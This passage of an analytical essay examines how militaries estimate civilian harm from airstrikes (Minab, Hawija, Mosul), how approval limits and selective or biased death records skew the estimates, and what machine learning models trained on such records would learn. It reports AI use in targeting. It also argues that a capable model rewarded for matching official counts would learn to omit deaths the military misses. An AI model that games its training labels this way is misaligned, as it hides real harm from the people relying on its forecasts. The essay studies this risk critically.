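The Pentagon had not released its inquiry when these reports appeared. Cohen reports that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and that by early July nobody had ordered the fuller intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One American official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review. Satellite images and several separate reports support the main facts about the old label, so these are fairly secure. Accounts of who saw which warning, and why they went ahead, still rest mostly on anonymous sources.

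### What AI had to do with it

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reprinted in Oman Observer). Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. By September, officials involved in the inquiry had named overreliance on AI as one of the causes, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, because the same officials also blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

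The overreliance seems to have come from what people expected the software to check. Some staff at Central Command thought Maven would flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets, according to the officials cited by 凤凰网. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, these staff and Palantir each thought the other was responsible for checking the data.

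The March and September accounts can both be true. People had classified the building as military long before the war, and the label was presumably correct at the time, but software may have made the old label easier to act on. Orenstein (2026) suggests in *When Intelligence Fails* that an AI system without a step for verifying old data could have made the label seem better supported by analysis than it was. Völkerrechtsblog argues that "human error" cannot be cleanly separated from software that shapes how people process intelligence, so the duty to verify targets should cover the software too.

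This is a plausible account of the danger, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it happened at Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials as saying that the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report establishes that an AI system selected the school. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings, and it is also unclear how this fits with staff expecting Maven to produce warnings. The warnings may have appeared in another program or to different people.

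### What planners could have foreseen

The military usually replies that some of these outcomes were accidents nobody could have foreseen. Central Command called the civilian deaths at Baghuz accidental, and the Pentagon called the Kabul strike a "tragic mistake". This reply has a sound legal basis, because commanders are not judged in hindsight under the proportionality rule, but it fits some cases better than others.

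It works best for late arrivals, because no reasonable check would have shown a crew that a particular car was about to turn the corner. The military could still allow for such cars across a campaign.

Planners of the Jadida strike may have had no way to learn that Islamic State had hidden explosives in the building. Their failure to anticipate the civilians inside is harder to excuse. Waiting was dangerous, because Iraqi troops were within 65 metres of the building and under threat from snipers. But the planners had conflicting information about civilians, and weather had left them without video for two days, so a lack of recent sightings meant very little. Emery goes further and says that the military assumed away a high probability of civilian harm that its own earlier assessment had recognised.

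The reply is weak in the West Mosul case, where personnel had noticed the children. They could not have known how many people would die, but the possibility that the children lived there was obvious enough to consider. The Kabul case is harder to judge. A crew can make an honest mistake about a driver, especially in a hurried operation, but the military had long warned of such mistakes in its own instruction.

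The reply fails for Minab because the target was a fixed building, its new use was visible in public images, and the United States helped choose the day the war began. Rechecking old targets would have been feasible. If each check took four hours, 100 analysts could have reviewed 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. Even the March finding that people relied on old data in good faith would not explain why nobody checked the data.

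Lawyers disagree about how serious that failure was. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the attack was indiscriminate and resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, but had received no answers from the United States. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Orenstein, Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's reasoning about the war crime. Orenstein thinks that failing to verify the building would break the duty to take precautions, but that a mistake based on old data falls short of the intent required for a war crime. He wrote before the reports of bypassed warnings, which strengthen the case that commanders were careless. However, a commander who was warned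 about old data would not necessarily have known that children were inside.

Hathaway and Khan object to judging each case separately, arguing that some errors are the predictable result of a system that does little to learn from its mistakes. A military that has attacked homes by mistake before can foresee that it will happen again, even if a commander cannot foresee which building will turn out to be a home.

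### What better weapon modelling would fix

Better modelling would reduce some errors. McNeal attributed 22% of harmful incidents in Central Command's planned operations to malfunctioning weapons, and engineers could add tested failure rates to the estimate. They could also measure more precisely how blast and fragments injure people in different kinds of building. Because the current radii are deliberately large, some of this work would lower the estimates. That would be an improvement only if the information about who was there was correct.

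A better blast model would have done little in the cases above. Even with a perfect one, planners would still have counted the driver in Kabul as a militant and the school in Minab as part of a base. They would also have left out the children in West Mosul for as long as they thought the children were passing through. In Jadida, a model of secondary explosions could have helped, but only if planners had known or suspected that the house contained explosives. More accurate weapons would not help either when the crew has chosen the wrong building.

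Planners could allow for the chance that their information is wrong. Suppose one in every 200 buildings listed as purely military has become a school or a block of flats with 100 people inside. The worksheet for each listed building would show zero civilians in the target, but the average strike on a listed building would put 0.5 civilians at risk. The military could estimate this error rate before a war, without counting casualties, by checking a random sample of listed buildings against recent images and local records.

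## How approval thresholds bias the estimates

A limit on expected deaths gives everyone who wants a strike to go ahead a reason to prefer a low estimate. Analysts under pressure may keep changing the plan or its assumptions until the estimate falls below the limit. Even if analysts are honest and under no pressure, the limit tends to let through strikes whose danger they have underestimated by chance. Both effects can make the estimates for approved strikes too low.

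### The bomb factory in Hawija

Two Dutch F-16s bombed the car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, on the night of 2 June 2015. The American planners expected no civilian deaths. According to The Intercept, they thought the bombs would affect only one civilian structure, a shed.

The bombs set off the explosives inside the factory. United States Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015) describes a shock wave visible more than 750 feet (230 metres) from the target, well into a residential area that began about 500 feet away. US Central Command's *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015) lists 136 buildings destroyed and 544 damaged. Khan reports that most of the dead came from displaced families who could not afford rent and were squatting in abandoned houses in the industrial zone. The military had not known that these families were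 there.

The usual figure of up to 70 deaths comes from the military's investigation, but the investigating officer took it from news reports. The officer concluded only that the strike had probably caused civilian casualties. The Dutch government now accepts at least 70 deaths. PAX, which interviewed 119 civilians affected by the strike, puts the number at 85 or more.

The CIA agreed that Islamic State probably used the site but warned planners that a residential neighbourhood next to it could suffer collateral damage. The American commander approved the strike on 29 May, one day after a working group cleared the target for further development.

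### Making the estimate "executable"

The American chief of targets told investigators that his staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target just to make the CDE 'executable'". He called this standard practice in the war against Islamic State. According to other testimony quoted by Hathaway and Khan, officials asked for weapons with a smaller collateral effects radius if an estimate was too high. One specialist complained that the "customer" usually wanted a building completely destroyed but also wanted a "low" result.

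A limit works as intended when it leads planners to choose a smaller bomb that kills fewer people. But changing the bomb may reduce only the harm that the estimate covers. Suppose the first plan for striking a bomb factory would kill six neighbours with the bombs themselves and, on average, another five through secondary explosions, which the estimate leaves out. The estimate is six, but the expected toll is 11. Smaller bombs cut the estimate to zero but the expected toll only to five. A commander with a limit of zero would therefore reject the first plan but approve the second, which would still kill five people on average.

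The chief of targets called the Hawija estimate "perfectly accurate" because the method does not account for secondary explosions. The estimate may have followed the method correctly, but it did not accurately predict the civilian harm.

He also thought that nobody could have predicted such a large explosion. The investigating officer agreed, and noted that 13 other recent strikes on bomb factories, some of them after Hawija, had caused no comparable damage. Those 13 strikes are weak reassurance, because they are consistent with a true disaster rate of up to about one in five. Even if only one such strike in 14 killed 70 people, the average would be five deaths per strike. The officer still recommended that planners assume attacks on these places will cause some secondary explosions.

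The Intercept cites a June 2015 Dutch foreign ministry email with an estimate that the factory held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives. It is unclear whether the planners had that figure before the strike. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argues that even if planners cannot calculate the effects of a secondary explosion, they can find out that explosives are present and roughly how large a blast to expect.

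Hathaway and Khan think that the need for an estimate low enough to allow the strike probably led planners to choose the weapons that set off the explosives. This is hard to test, because heavier bombs would presumably have set them off too. The limit had a clearer effect on who could carry out the strike. According to Khan, the Dutch military flew only strikes that were expected to kill no civilians, so an estimate of even one death would have ruled out Dutch aircraft. The Americans might still have sent their own aircraft.

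### What the Dutch inquiries found

In 2020 the Dutch government set up the Sorgdrager Commission to find out why civilians had died in the bombing of Hawija. *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (Dutch News, 2025) reports that the Netherlands agreed to the strike after American advice that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. But families were sleeping in the industrial district, and the advice would have been sensible only if people just worked there.

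Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports the commission's finding that poor American intelligence, and the inability of the Dutch to check it, had played a major role. But according to Airwars, documents released in 2020 show that the "red card holder", the Dutch official who could veto Dutch participation in a strike, knew beforehand that the risk to civilians might be greater than the estimate indicated. The Dutch limit applied to the estimate, so a strike could comply with the limit even if the official responsible thought the real risk was higher.

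The commission reopened its inquiry in 2025, after the defence ministry found video that a Dutch F-16 had taken the morning after the strike. The ministry had told the commission that the recording no longer existed. A separate inquiry found no sign that anyone had withheld it deliberately. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament, summarises the new findings. A week after the strike, the defence minister and senior officials saw a compilation that included parts of the video. The commission concluded that it must have been clear to them that civilians had almost certainly died. It also said that the Dutch detachment commander should have mentioned suspected civilian casualties in his mission report. Parliament did not receive a detailed account until November 2019. The government has apologised but still considers the strike lawful.

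Dutch aircraft also bombed a building at the University of Mosul in March 2016, killing seven civilians. American planners had estimated the casualties seven weeks earlier, when they believed Islamic State members and their families were living there. By the time of the strike, the fighters seem to have gone, and two civilian families were moving out to escape the bombing. Just Security reports that seven weeks was within the permitted period. Under such rules, staff may spend hours reworking an estimate that is above the approval limit, but they have little reason to revisit one that is already below it.

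### Children on a roof and strikes moved to night

When planners added the three children on the Mosul roof to their casualty worksheet in early 2017, they also reclassified the house from a place where Islamic State fighters slept to a weapons factory. Hathaway and Khan explain that a more valuable target could justify the higher expected toll without review by a higher authority.

The estimate went up in this case, so nobody had lowered it to fit the limit. But when the limit depends on the target's value, raising that value has the same effect as lowering the estimate. The planners may have had new intelligence about the house, but New York Times reporters found no evidence of an Islamic State target there, and the fighters' actual lodging, across the street, was untouched. The reporters counted 12 deaths, while the coalition admitted to one in what appears to be the same strike, according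 to Airwars.

Planners can also lower an estimate by choosing a time when they expect civilians to be away. Before the March 2016 strike in West Mosul, surveillance showed ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site. The planners classed the children as passing through and decided that bombing at night would reduce the danger. One participant in the meeting thought the children lived in or near the compound, based on what she knew about where local families let their children play. She objected, but the strike went ahead.

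Planners reasoned in the same way about a Mosul hospital in February 2017. They had taken it off a restricted target list because they believed only Islamic State was using it. A week before the strike, they saw images of children there and decided that attacking at night would "alleviate collateral concerns". The strike killed at least four civilians and injured six.

A planner who assumes that the children are visitors gets a lower estimate for a night attack, because visitors are less likely than residents to be there at night. None of these files proves that anyone chose an assumption to get below a limit, and the planners may have believed the assumptions they made.

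A military could check its own records for signs that an approval threshold is affecting its estimates. Suppose the limit is ten expected civilian deaths, and analysts produce 60 final estimates of nine or ten but only five of 11 or 12. They are probably adjusting plans to fit the limit. That could be harmless if the new plans are safer, so the military would also need to compare actual deaths. If strikes with reworked estimates kill more civilians on average than strikes that initially received the same estimate, the reworking has lowered the estimates by more than it lowered the risk to civilians.

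### How honest estimates become too low

Now suppose nobody pressures the analysts. A military is considering 100 strikes, of which 50 would kill two civilians each and 50 would kill ten each. The analysts give the right figure 80% of the time and the other figure 20%.

| | Forecast of 2 | Forecast of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that would kill 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Strikes that would kill 10 | 10 | 40 |
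| Mean deaths per strike | 3.6 | 8.4 |

Across all 100 strikes the forecasts average six deaths, and so does the truth. A commander with a limit of five approves the 50 strikes with a forecast of two. They should kill 100 people according to the forecasts, but they kill

40 × 2 + 10 × 10 = 180,

or 3.6 each.

The limit has not changed any of the forecasts. The forecasts of two deaths were already too low by 1.6 on average, and the forecasts of ten were too high by the same amount. These errors cancel out in the full list, but the strikes with high forecasts never take place, so only the underestimates remain.

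Reworking forecasts adds to the problem even when analysts do it honestly. Suppose they independently reassess the 50 strikes with a forecast of ten deaths, again with 80% accuracy, and the commander approves any with a new forecast of two. Another 16 strikes go ahead. Eight kill two people each and eight kill ten each, for an average of six, which is above the limit. The average for all 66 approved strikes rises to 4.2, although each has a forecast of two.

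The analysts would do better to recheck the low forecasts. If the commander approved only strikes forecast to kill two people both times, 34 would go ahead and kill an average of about 2.5 people. But the commander would also reject eight strikes that would have killed only two.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed a closely related effect. People who choose the option with the best estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because someone has overestimated it, and often both are true. Planners who choose the option with the lowest forecast of civilian deaths should therefore expect it to kill more civilians than forecast.

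The effect can be large. With three equally good options, the estimate for the one that looks best is too favourable by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. This bias shrinks slowly as the options' true values move apart, because the option that looks best is more often the one that is best. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives a bias of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

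A planner comparing several ways to attack one target faces the same problem. Suppose three plans would each kill four people on average, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one death. The lowest of the three estimates will average about 3.2. If software compares 100 such plans, the lowest estimate will average about 1.5, but the chosen plan would still kill four people on average. Real errors are only partly independent. If every estimate relies on the same mistaken belief about who lives next door to the target, comparing more plans will neither worsen that error nor reveal it.

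A commander applying a limit approves every strike that passes, not just the best one, but the cause of the bias is the same. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what is known about similar cases. In a simple version, the correction moves each estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + r × (estimate − average).

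Here r is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the estimates are more reliable. In the example of 100 strikes, r is 0.6, so a forecast of two becomes 3.6 and a forecast of ten becomes 8.4. The commander would approve the same 50 strikes, but with an accurate expectation of how many people they would kill. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes this kind of correction for experimental results, which are also biased if they are selected and then taken at face value.

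The right correction depends on how dangerous the candidate strikes are. If 80 of the 100 strikes would each kill ten people, perhaps because the fighting has moved into a crowded city, strikes with a forecast of two deaths would kill six people on average. A commander with a limit of five should then refuse strikes that would have been acceptable in the first example, even though the analysts are just as accurate and their forecast is the same.

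### Keeping or removing the limit

A limit can save lives even if the estimates are biased. The 50 strikes that the commander refused in the example would have killed 420 people, more than twice as many as the approved strikes killed. The limit worked because the estimates were better than chance at separating the more dangerous strikes from the less dangerous ones.

The American records also give some support to the view that limits restrain commanders. Officials told Khan that they discarded targets with an expected toll above the cutoff value. This suggests stronger restraint than Gersten's account, in which a superior always agreed to exceed the cutoff. Hathaway and Khan believe that removing the cutoff in 2018 loosened the review of strikes with high estimates.

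Limits are meant to force a discussion about how much harm is acceptable, but staff can end up discussing how to get the estimate below the limit instead. At Hawija, staff spent hours on the estimate, but the method left out the explosives that made the factory a target. A former senior official told Khan that the procedures gave the people involved a "psychological veneer", because they could tell themselves they had followed the process.

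Removing the limit would weaken one incentive to underestimate, since an analyst would gain little by reducing an estimate from 11 to 10. But it would not remove the bias, because commanders would still have to apply the proportionality rule, and a low estimate would make a strike easier to approve.

Suppose a commander with no limit judges the 100 strikes individually and approves 90% of those with a forecast of two deaths and 30% of those with a forecast of ten. If the analysts' errors are spread evenly, the 60 approved strikes have an average forecast of 4.0 deaths but kill an average of 4.8 people. The bias is half as large as it was under the limit, but the strikes kill 288 people instead of 180. To eliminate the bias, the commander would have to ignore the estimates or the military would have to calibrate them. Pressure on analysts would also be harder to detect without a limit, because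 suspicious estimates would no longer cluster below a fixed number.

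## What a model learns from biased estimates and death counts

The American worksheet relies on fixed tables, so its errors persist until someone changes the tables. Engineers could instead fit a machine learning model to records of past strikes. Lewis and Goodman supported this idea in Just Security, citing the Google program that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016 as evidence that machine learning can find patterns people miss. But few strikes have a death toll as undisputed as the winner of a Go game, so what a model learns about strikes depends on which death toll the engineers treat as correct.

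### Three possible training targets

A model's target, or label, is the figure it learns to predict. For strikes, engineers could use the pre-strike estimate, the official death count or the true toll.

Estimates are the easiest data to collect, and they exist even for some strikes that never took place. A model trained on them learns to imitate the analysts who made them. It would leave out passers-by and secondary explosions because the analysts do, so it would mostly produce the same estimates faster.

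Official death counts are closer to what a commander needs to know. But if the military enters zero for every strike without an accepted allegation, a zero can mean that the strike killed no civilians or that no one checked.

Ideally, a model would learn to predict the true death toll, but investigators have rarely established it. Khan and Gopal's survey in northern Iraq covered 103 strikes, of which about 20 killed civilians. That sample is large enough for a rough test of a model, but far too small to train one to forecast deaths for every combination of weapon, building and time of day.

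Engineers usually train a model to predict numbers by minimising its average squared error. Suppose that a group of strikes have identical records, so the model has to give them all the same forecast, c. If L is the label, then

E[(L − c)²] = variance of L + (mean of L − c)².

The choice of c does not affect the variance, so the error is smallest when c is the mean of L. With enough data, a flexible model therefore learns the average label for each kind of strike. If the files list zero, zero and six deaths for three similar strikes, the forecast that minimizes the error is two, even if the strikes actually killed three, two and ten people, an average of five.

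This calibrates the model to its records, because its forecasts match the average label. It is calibrated to the real world only if the average label matches the average number of deaths.

### How uneven detection reverses a ranking

Let μ(x) be the average number of civilians killed by strikes with features x, such as the type of target and the weapon, and let d(x) be the detection rate for those strikes. The model learns the average recorded count, so if the military records no false deaths,

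learned forecast = d(x) × μ(x).

In a hypothetical example, a military is much better at detecting deaths from strikes on vehicles than deaths inside buildings, because its cameras can film vehicles in the open.

| Target | True mean deaths | Detection rate | Learned forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 4.0 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Vehicles | 1.2 | 90% | 1.08 |

The model ranks strikes on buildings as slightly safer than strikes on vehicles, although building strikes kill more than three times as many people. A commander who therefore replaced 100 strikes on vehicles with 100 on buildings would expect to save eight lives but would kill 280 more people.

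The order reverses only if the gap in detection outweighs the gap in deaths. If the military detected 30% of the deaths in buildings, the model would forecast 1.2 deaths for buildings and rank the two correctly, though its forecast would still omit most of the deaths.

Engineers normally test a model on records not used in training, but this can't reveal the error because the test records would also show averages of 1.0 and 1.08, and the model would look perfect. If another model correctly forecast four deaths for buildings, its forecast would look four times too high, and engineers choosing between the two models would discard the correct one. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), a study of software that outlines structures in medical images, calls this the "Biased Ruler" effect. It also found that training on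 the biased labels amplified the bias.

More records of the same kind would not help either. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) explains that an observed count alone is not enough to work out both the true count and the share that went unreported. It cites data on human rights violations in Colombia, where reporting bias is especially strong in regions with high political suppression. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) shows that if every group reported harm at the same rate, differences in reports would at least put a lower bound on the differences in harm. Strike records do not justify assuming equal rates, because detecting harm depends on roofs, footage and whether planners expected civilians.

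### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of error in a commercial model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The model was meant to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict medical costs. The researchers compared its scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

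The model was well calibrated for costs. Black patients with the median score cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. Cost here corresponds to the official death count, illness to the true toll, and access to care to the detection rate.

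If the model had treated equally sick patients equally, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model was biased even though its developers had not given it the patients' race.

The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The cost model's highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, against 12.1% for the other model's, so anyone who judged the two by how well they predicted costs would have preferred the more biased one.

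Doctors reviewed the model's recommendations but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the program had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health. This is one reason to doubt that an officer reviewing a model's forecasts will catch a consistent error in them.

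The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. The researchers could find and reduce the error because the hospital had diagnoses and blood tests for the same patients. For most strikes, the military has no comparable second source of data.

### Outcomes missing for refused and unchecked strikes

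The examples so far assume that every strike has a label, even if the label is wrong. In practice, only strikes that a commander approved have outcomes, and the military mostly checks those that led to an allegation. Computer scientists call such data selectively labelled.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) described the first kind of gap using bail decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them, and judges do not release people at random. For the same problem in lending, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate the models are for applicants in general.

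Suppose planners propose 100 strikes near schools, and commanders approve ten because a drone crew watched those schools and found them empty. The ten strikes kill nobody. If the records omit what the crew saw, a model will learn that strikes near schools are safe and forecast zero deaths for the other 90, where the schools may be full. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that selective labels, meaning outcomes recorded only for the cases a decision-maker selected, are a bigger problem when the decision-maker had information that the algorithm lacks.

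Researchers found a way around this problem for bail decisions. Some judges are more lenient than others, and courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Researchers can start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, have an algorithm choose which of them it would also jail until its jailing rate matches that of stricter judges, and then compare crime rates among the defendants the algorithm and the stricter judges would release. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

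This result is a good argument for learning from selective records, but the method would be hard to apply to strikes. Similar strikes would have to be assigned at random to strict and lenient commanders, and every approved strike would need a reliable record of its outcome. Courts record whether a released defendant returns to court, but militaries do not routinely find out whether an approved strike killed civilians.

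The second gap can mislead a model even if every check is thorough and every label is correct. In another invented example, a military checks every strike on a place that looked crowded beforehand, but waits for an allegation of harm before checking strikes on places that looked empty.

| Appearance beforehand | Strikes | Deadly strikes | Strikes checked | Deadly strikes among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
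| Empty | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Crowded | 200 | 80 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |

A model trained on the checked strikes would learn that places that look empty are twice as dangerous as places that look crowded, when they are really an eighth as dangerous. A strike on a place that looks empty gets into the data only if someone outside the military had a reason to report it.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this kind of reversal in heart patients. They trained three models to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery, using electrocardiograms from patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive test of their arteries. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious heart problems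 within 30 days, so patients with higher risk scores tended to have fewer of these problems.

Some heart disease does not show up on an electrocardiogram. Doctors send patients with normal-looking recordings for further testing only if something else is worrying, such as the patient's symptoms. Among patients sent for further testing, a normal recording can therefore be a sign of disease, although it is reassuring in everyone else.

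The comparison is inexact because the researchers had to use a different outcome for untested patients. But models trained on types of heart attack that do show up on the recordings scored 0.680 to 0.709, so the change of outcome is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Those models are an imperfect control because they were trained on a different hospital's data.

Another option is to count every unchecked strike as harmless, but how well this works depends on how many deadly strikes lead to an allegation. In the example above, it would work well, giving rates of 4% for places that looked empty and 40% for those that looked crowded. But if the places that looked empty were in a region without phone coverage, where 500 of the 1,000 strikes were deadly and only ten led to an allegation, the model would learn a rate of 1% instead of 50%.

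Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study this practice in medicine, where researchers often treat untested patients as healthy. Sick patients are then recorded as sick only if they were tested. Doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend tests for women less often than for men. Whether it is safer to drop unchecked strikes or count them as harmless depends on why nobody checked them, which the military's files may not show.

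### When forecasts shape the next set of records

Low death counts would directly lower the forecasts of a model trained on them, unlike the current worksheet's estimates, which they cannot directly affect in this way. The model's forecasts could then influence which strikes commanders approve and which ones investigators check.

If a model's forecasts are too high, commanders may refuse the strikes, and there will be no outcomes to correct the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining a model only on approved cases can move it as far from the right answer as its design allows. In the paper's example, every loan applicant would repay, but the model starts with a slight preference for a tenth of them and rejects the rest. The lender sees repayments only from the people it accepted, so a single round of retraining raises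 the preference to the maximum.

Forecasts that are too low can fall further when investigators check poorly for deaths, even if commanders approve every strike. Suppose strikes on a certain kind of building kill four people on average, and the first model correctly forecasts four. Investigators work harder where they expect more deaths. The share of deaths they detect is proportional to the forecast, at 80% when the forecast is four and 40% when it is two, but it never drops below 10% because families report some deaths whatever the forecast.

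In the first round, the military records an average of 3.2 deaths per strike. The forecast looks a quarter too high, so engineers retrain the model to forecast 3.2. Investigators then detect only 64% of the deaths and record 2.56, so the forecast again looks too high. After 11 rounds of retraining, the forecast settles at 0.4, a tenth of the true figure. The model looks perfectly calibrated because the records also show 0.4.

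This decline can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, and each round of retraining looks like a reasonable response to the evidence. It would not happen if investigators checked strikes with equal care regardless of the forecast.

### Models that outperform their teachers

A model does not always reproduce the errors in its labels. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a simple formula fitted to an expert's past judgements can predict outcomes better than the expert. The formula applies the expert's usual reasoning every time, while a tired or distracted expert sometimes departs from it.

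The same could happen with strikes. Suppose strikes on a certain kind of building kill four people on average, and analysts' estimates vary at random between one and seven. A model trained on thousands of these estimates would learn to forecast four, which is more accurate than most of the individual estimates. In general,

learned forecast = mean true toll + mean error in the label,

where both means are for strikes with the same recorded features. Random errors in both directions cancel out, so the last term is zero. If the errors mostly run in one direction for some kinds of strike, the model learns them as if they were facts about those strikes.

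Large AI models can also outperform their teachers. In 2023 Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on labels produced by much weaker models. They measured the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 90% with correct labels, a student that scores 75% after learning from the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the training was changed to encourage confident answers. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

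Burns and colleagues argue that a strong model may already be able to do a task, in which case even flawed labels are enough to bring out the ability. This is the best reason to expect a similar result when a model is trained on flawed estimates of civilian harm from strikes. A large model's training data probably includes accounts of families sheltering in empty houses and of funerals held at home, and the model might use this information even if the military's analysts did not.

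Later work explains when a student will improve on its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a bound in which the student's gain depends on how much it disagrees with the teacher's labels, so the bound does not guarantee any gain for a student that reproduces the labels exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a limited number of training examples may be enough to stop a student from copying, even if the student and teacher are the same kind of model. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out a teacher's random noise, but that gaps in what the teacher can represent limit the student's performance.

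Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for linear models, the student filters out errors it cannot represent and reproduces in full those it can. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of five in two situations, but the student's error is three in one and six in the other. The difference depends only on whether the teachers' largest errors follow a pattern the student can reproduce.

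*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment on medical images that tested a similar condition. Researchers mislabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, then trained models on the mislabelled data. When software could not easily identify a patient's group from the images, the models' accuracy did not fall significantly, because they learned the correct pattern from the other patients. The easier the groups were to distinguish, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group.

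### Which errors in strike records would cancel out

Some errors in strike records are probably random. Analysts make arithmetic mistakes and judge the size of a building differently, and a model trained on many estimates would smooth out these errors. But there may be few of them, because the American course trains analysts to reach the same answer from the same facts. Most of the remaining errors are likely to be ones analysts share, such as using an outdated population table or omitting secondary explosions, and the model would learn those.

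Errors in the death counts are even less random. Investigators miss more deaths inside buildings, in places without internet access and in strikes where planners expected no civilians. A strike file normally lists the type of target, the location and the forecast, so a model could easily learn in which strikes the military undercounts deaths. The model in the example of buildings and vehicles arrives at 1.0 and 1.08 in this way.

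Removing the target type from the data would not solve the problem. The model could probably infer it from the weapon and the coordinates, much as the health model was biased without any data on race. If it couldn't, it would give both kinds of strike the same forecast. If there were equal numbers of each kind, that forecast would be 1.04, while the true average would be 2.6.

If detection were equally poor everywhere, a model would forecast too few deaths but still rank strikes correctly. At a detection rate of 40%, for example, it would forecast 1.6 deaths for buildings and 0.48 for vehicles.

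Biased death counts can still be a better training target than the estimates. They include some harm that the worksheet leaves out, such as deaths among passers-by, from secondary explosions and in homes that planners mistook for military buildings. If the worksheet gives zero for a kind of strike that kills four people on average, a learned forecast of 1.0 is closer to the truth. The danger is that people will trust the new figure more because it comes from real outcomes, or use it to choose between kinds of strike whose deaths are detected at different rates.

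A more capable model would not necessarily be safer. If engineers reward a model for matching official counts, it will score best by leaving out the deaths it predicts the military will miss, and it can predict these more accurately if it has learned how the military investigates strikes. Burns and colleagues raise a related concern that the student models in their own experiments may have had difficulty imitating the mistakes of weaker models, whereas future models will probably be very good at imitating human mistakes.

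Nobody could tell from the model's forecasts and the existing labels whether it had corrected the military's errors or copied them. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical unlabelled data and identical labels from every teacher, but training on a given teacher's labels improves the model in one situation and makes it worse in the other. Any method without correct labels will misjudge at least one of the two situations at least half the time. Their proof covers only linear models, but the difficulty for strikes is the same. A small set of reliable labels can show whether the model corrected the errors or copied them. For strikes, these labels would have to come from careful investigations of sites chosen without regard to the forecast or to whether anyone had complained.

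## AI systems already used in targeting and harm assessment

The AI systems that militaries are known to use in targeting draw on estimates of civilian harm or the data behind them. Software can search the data for civilians near a target, check an estimate against a limit before recommending a strike, or summarise information for the staff who deal with civilian harm. The public evidence is better for some of these uses than for others. The systems do not seem to forecast civilian deaths from records of past strikes.

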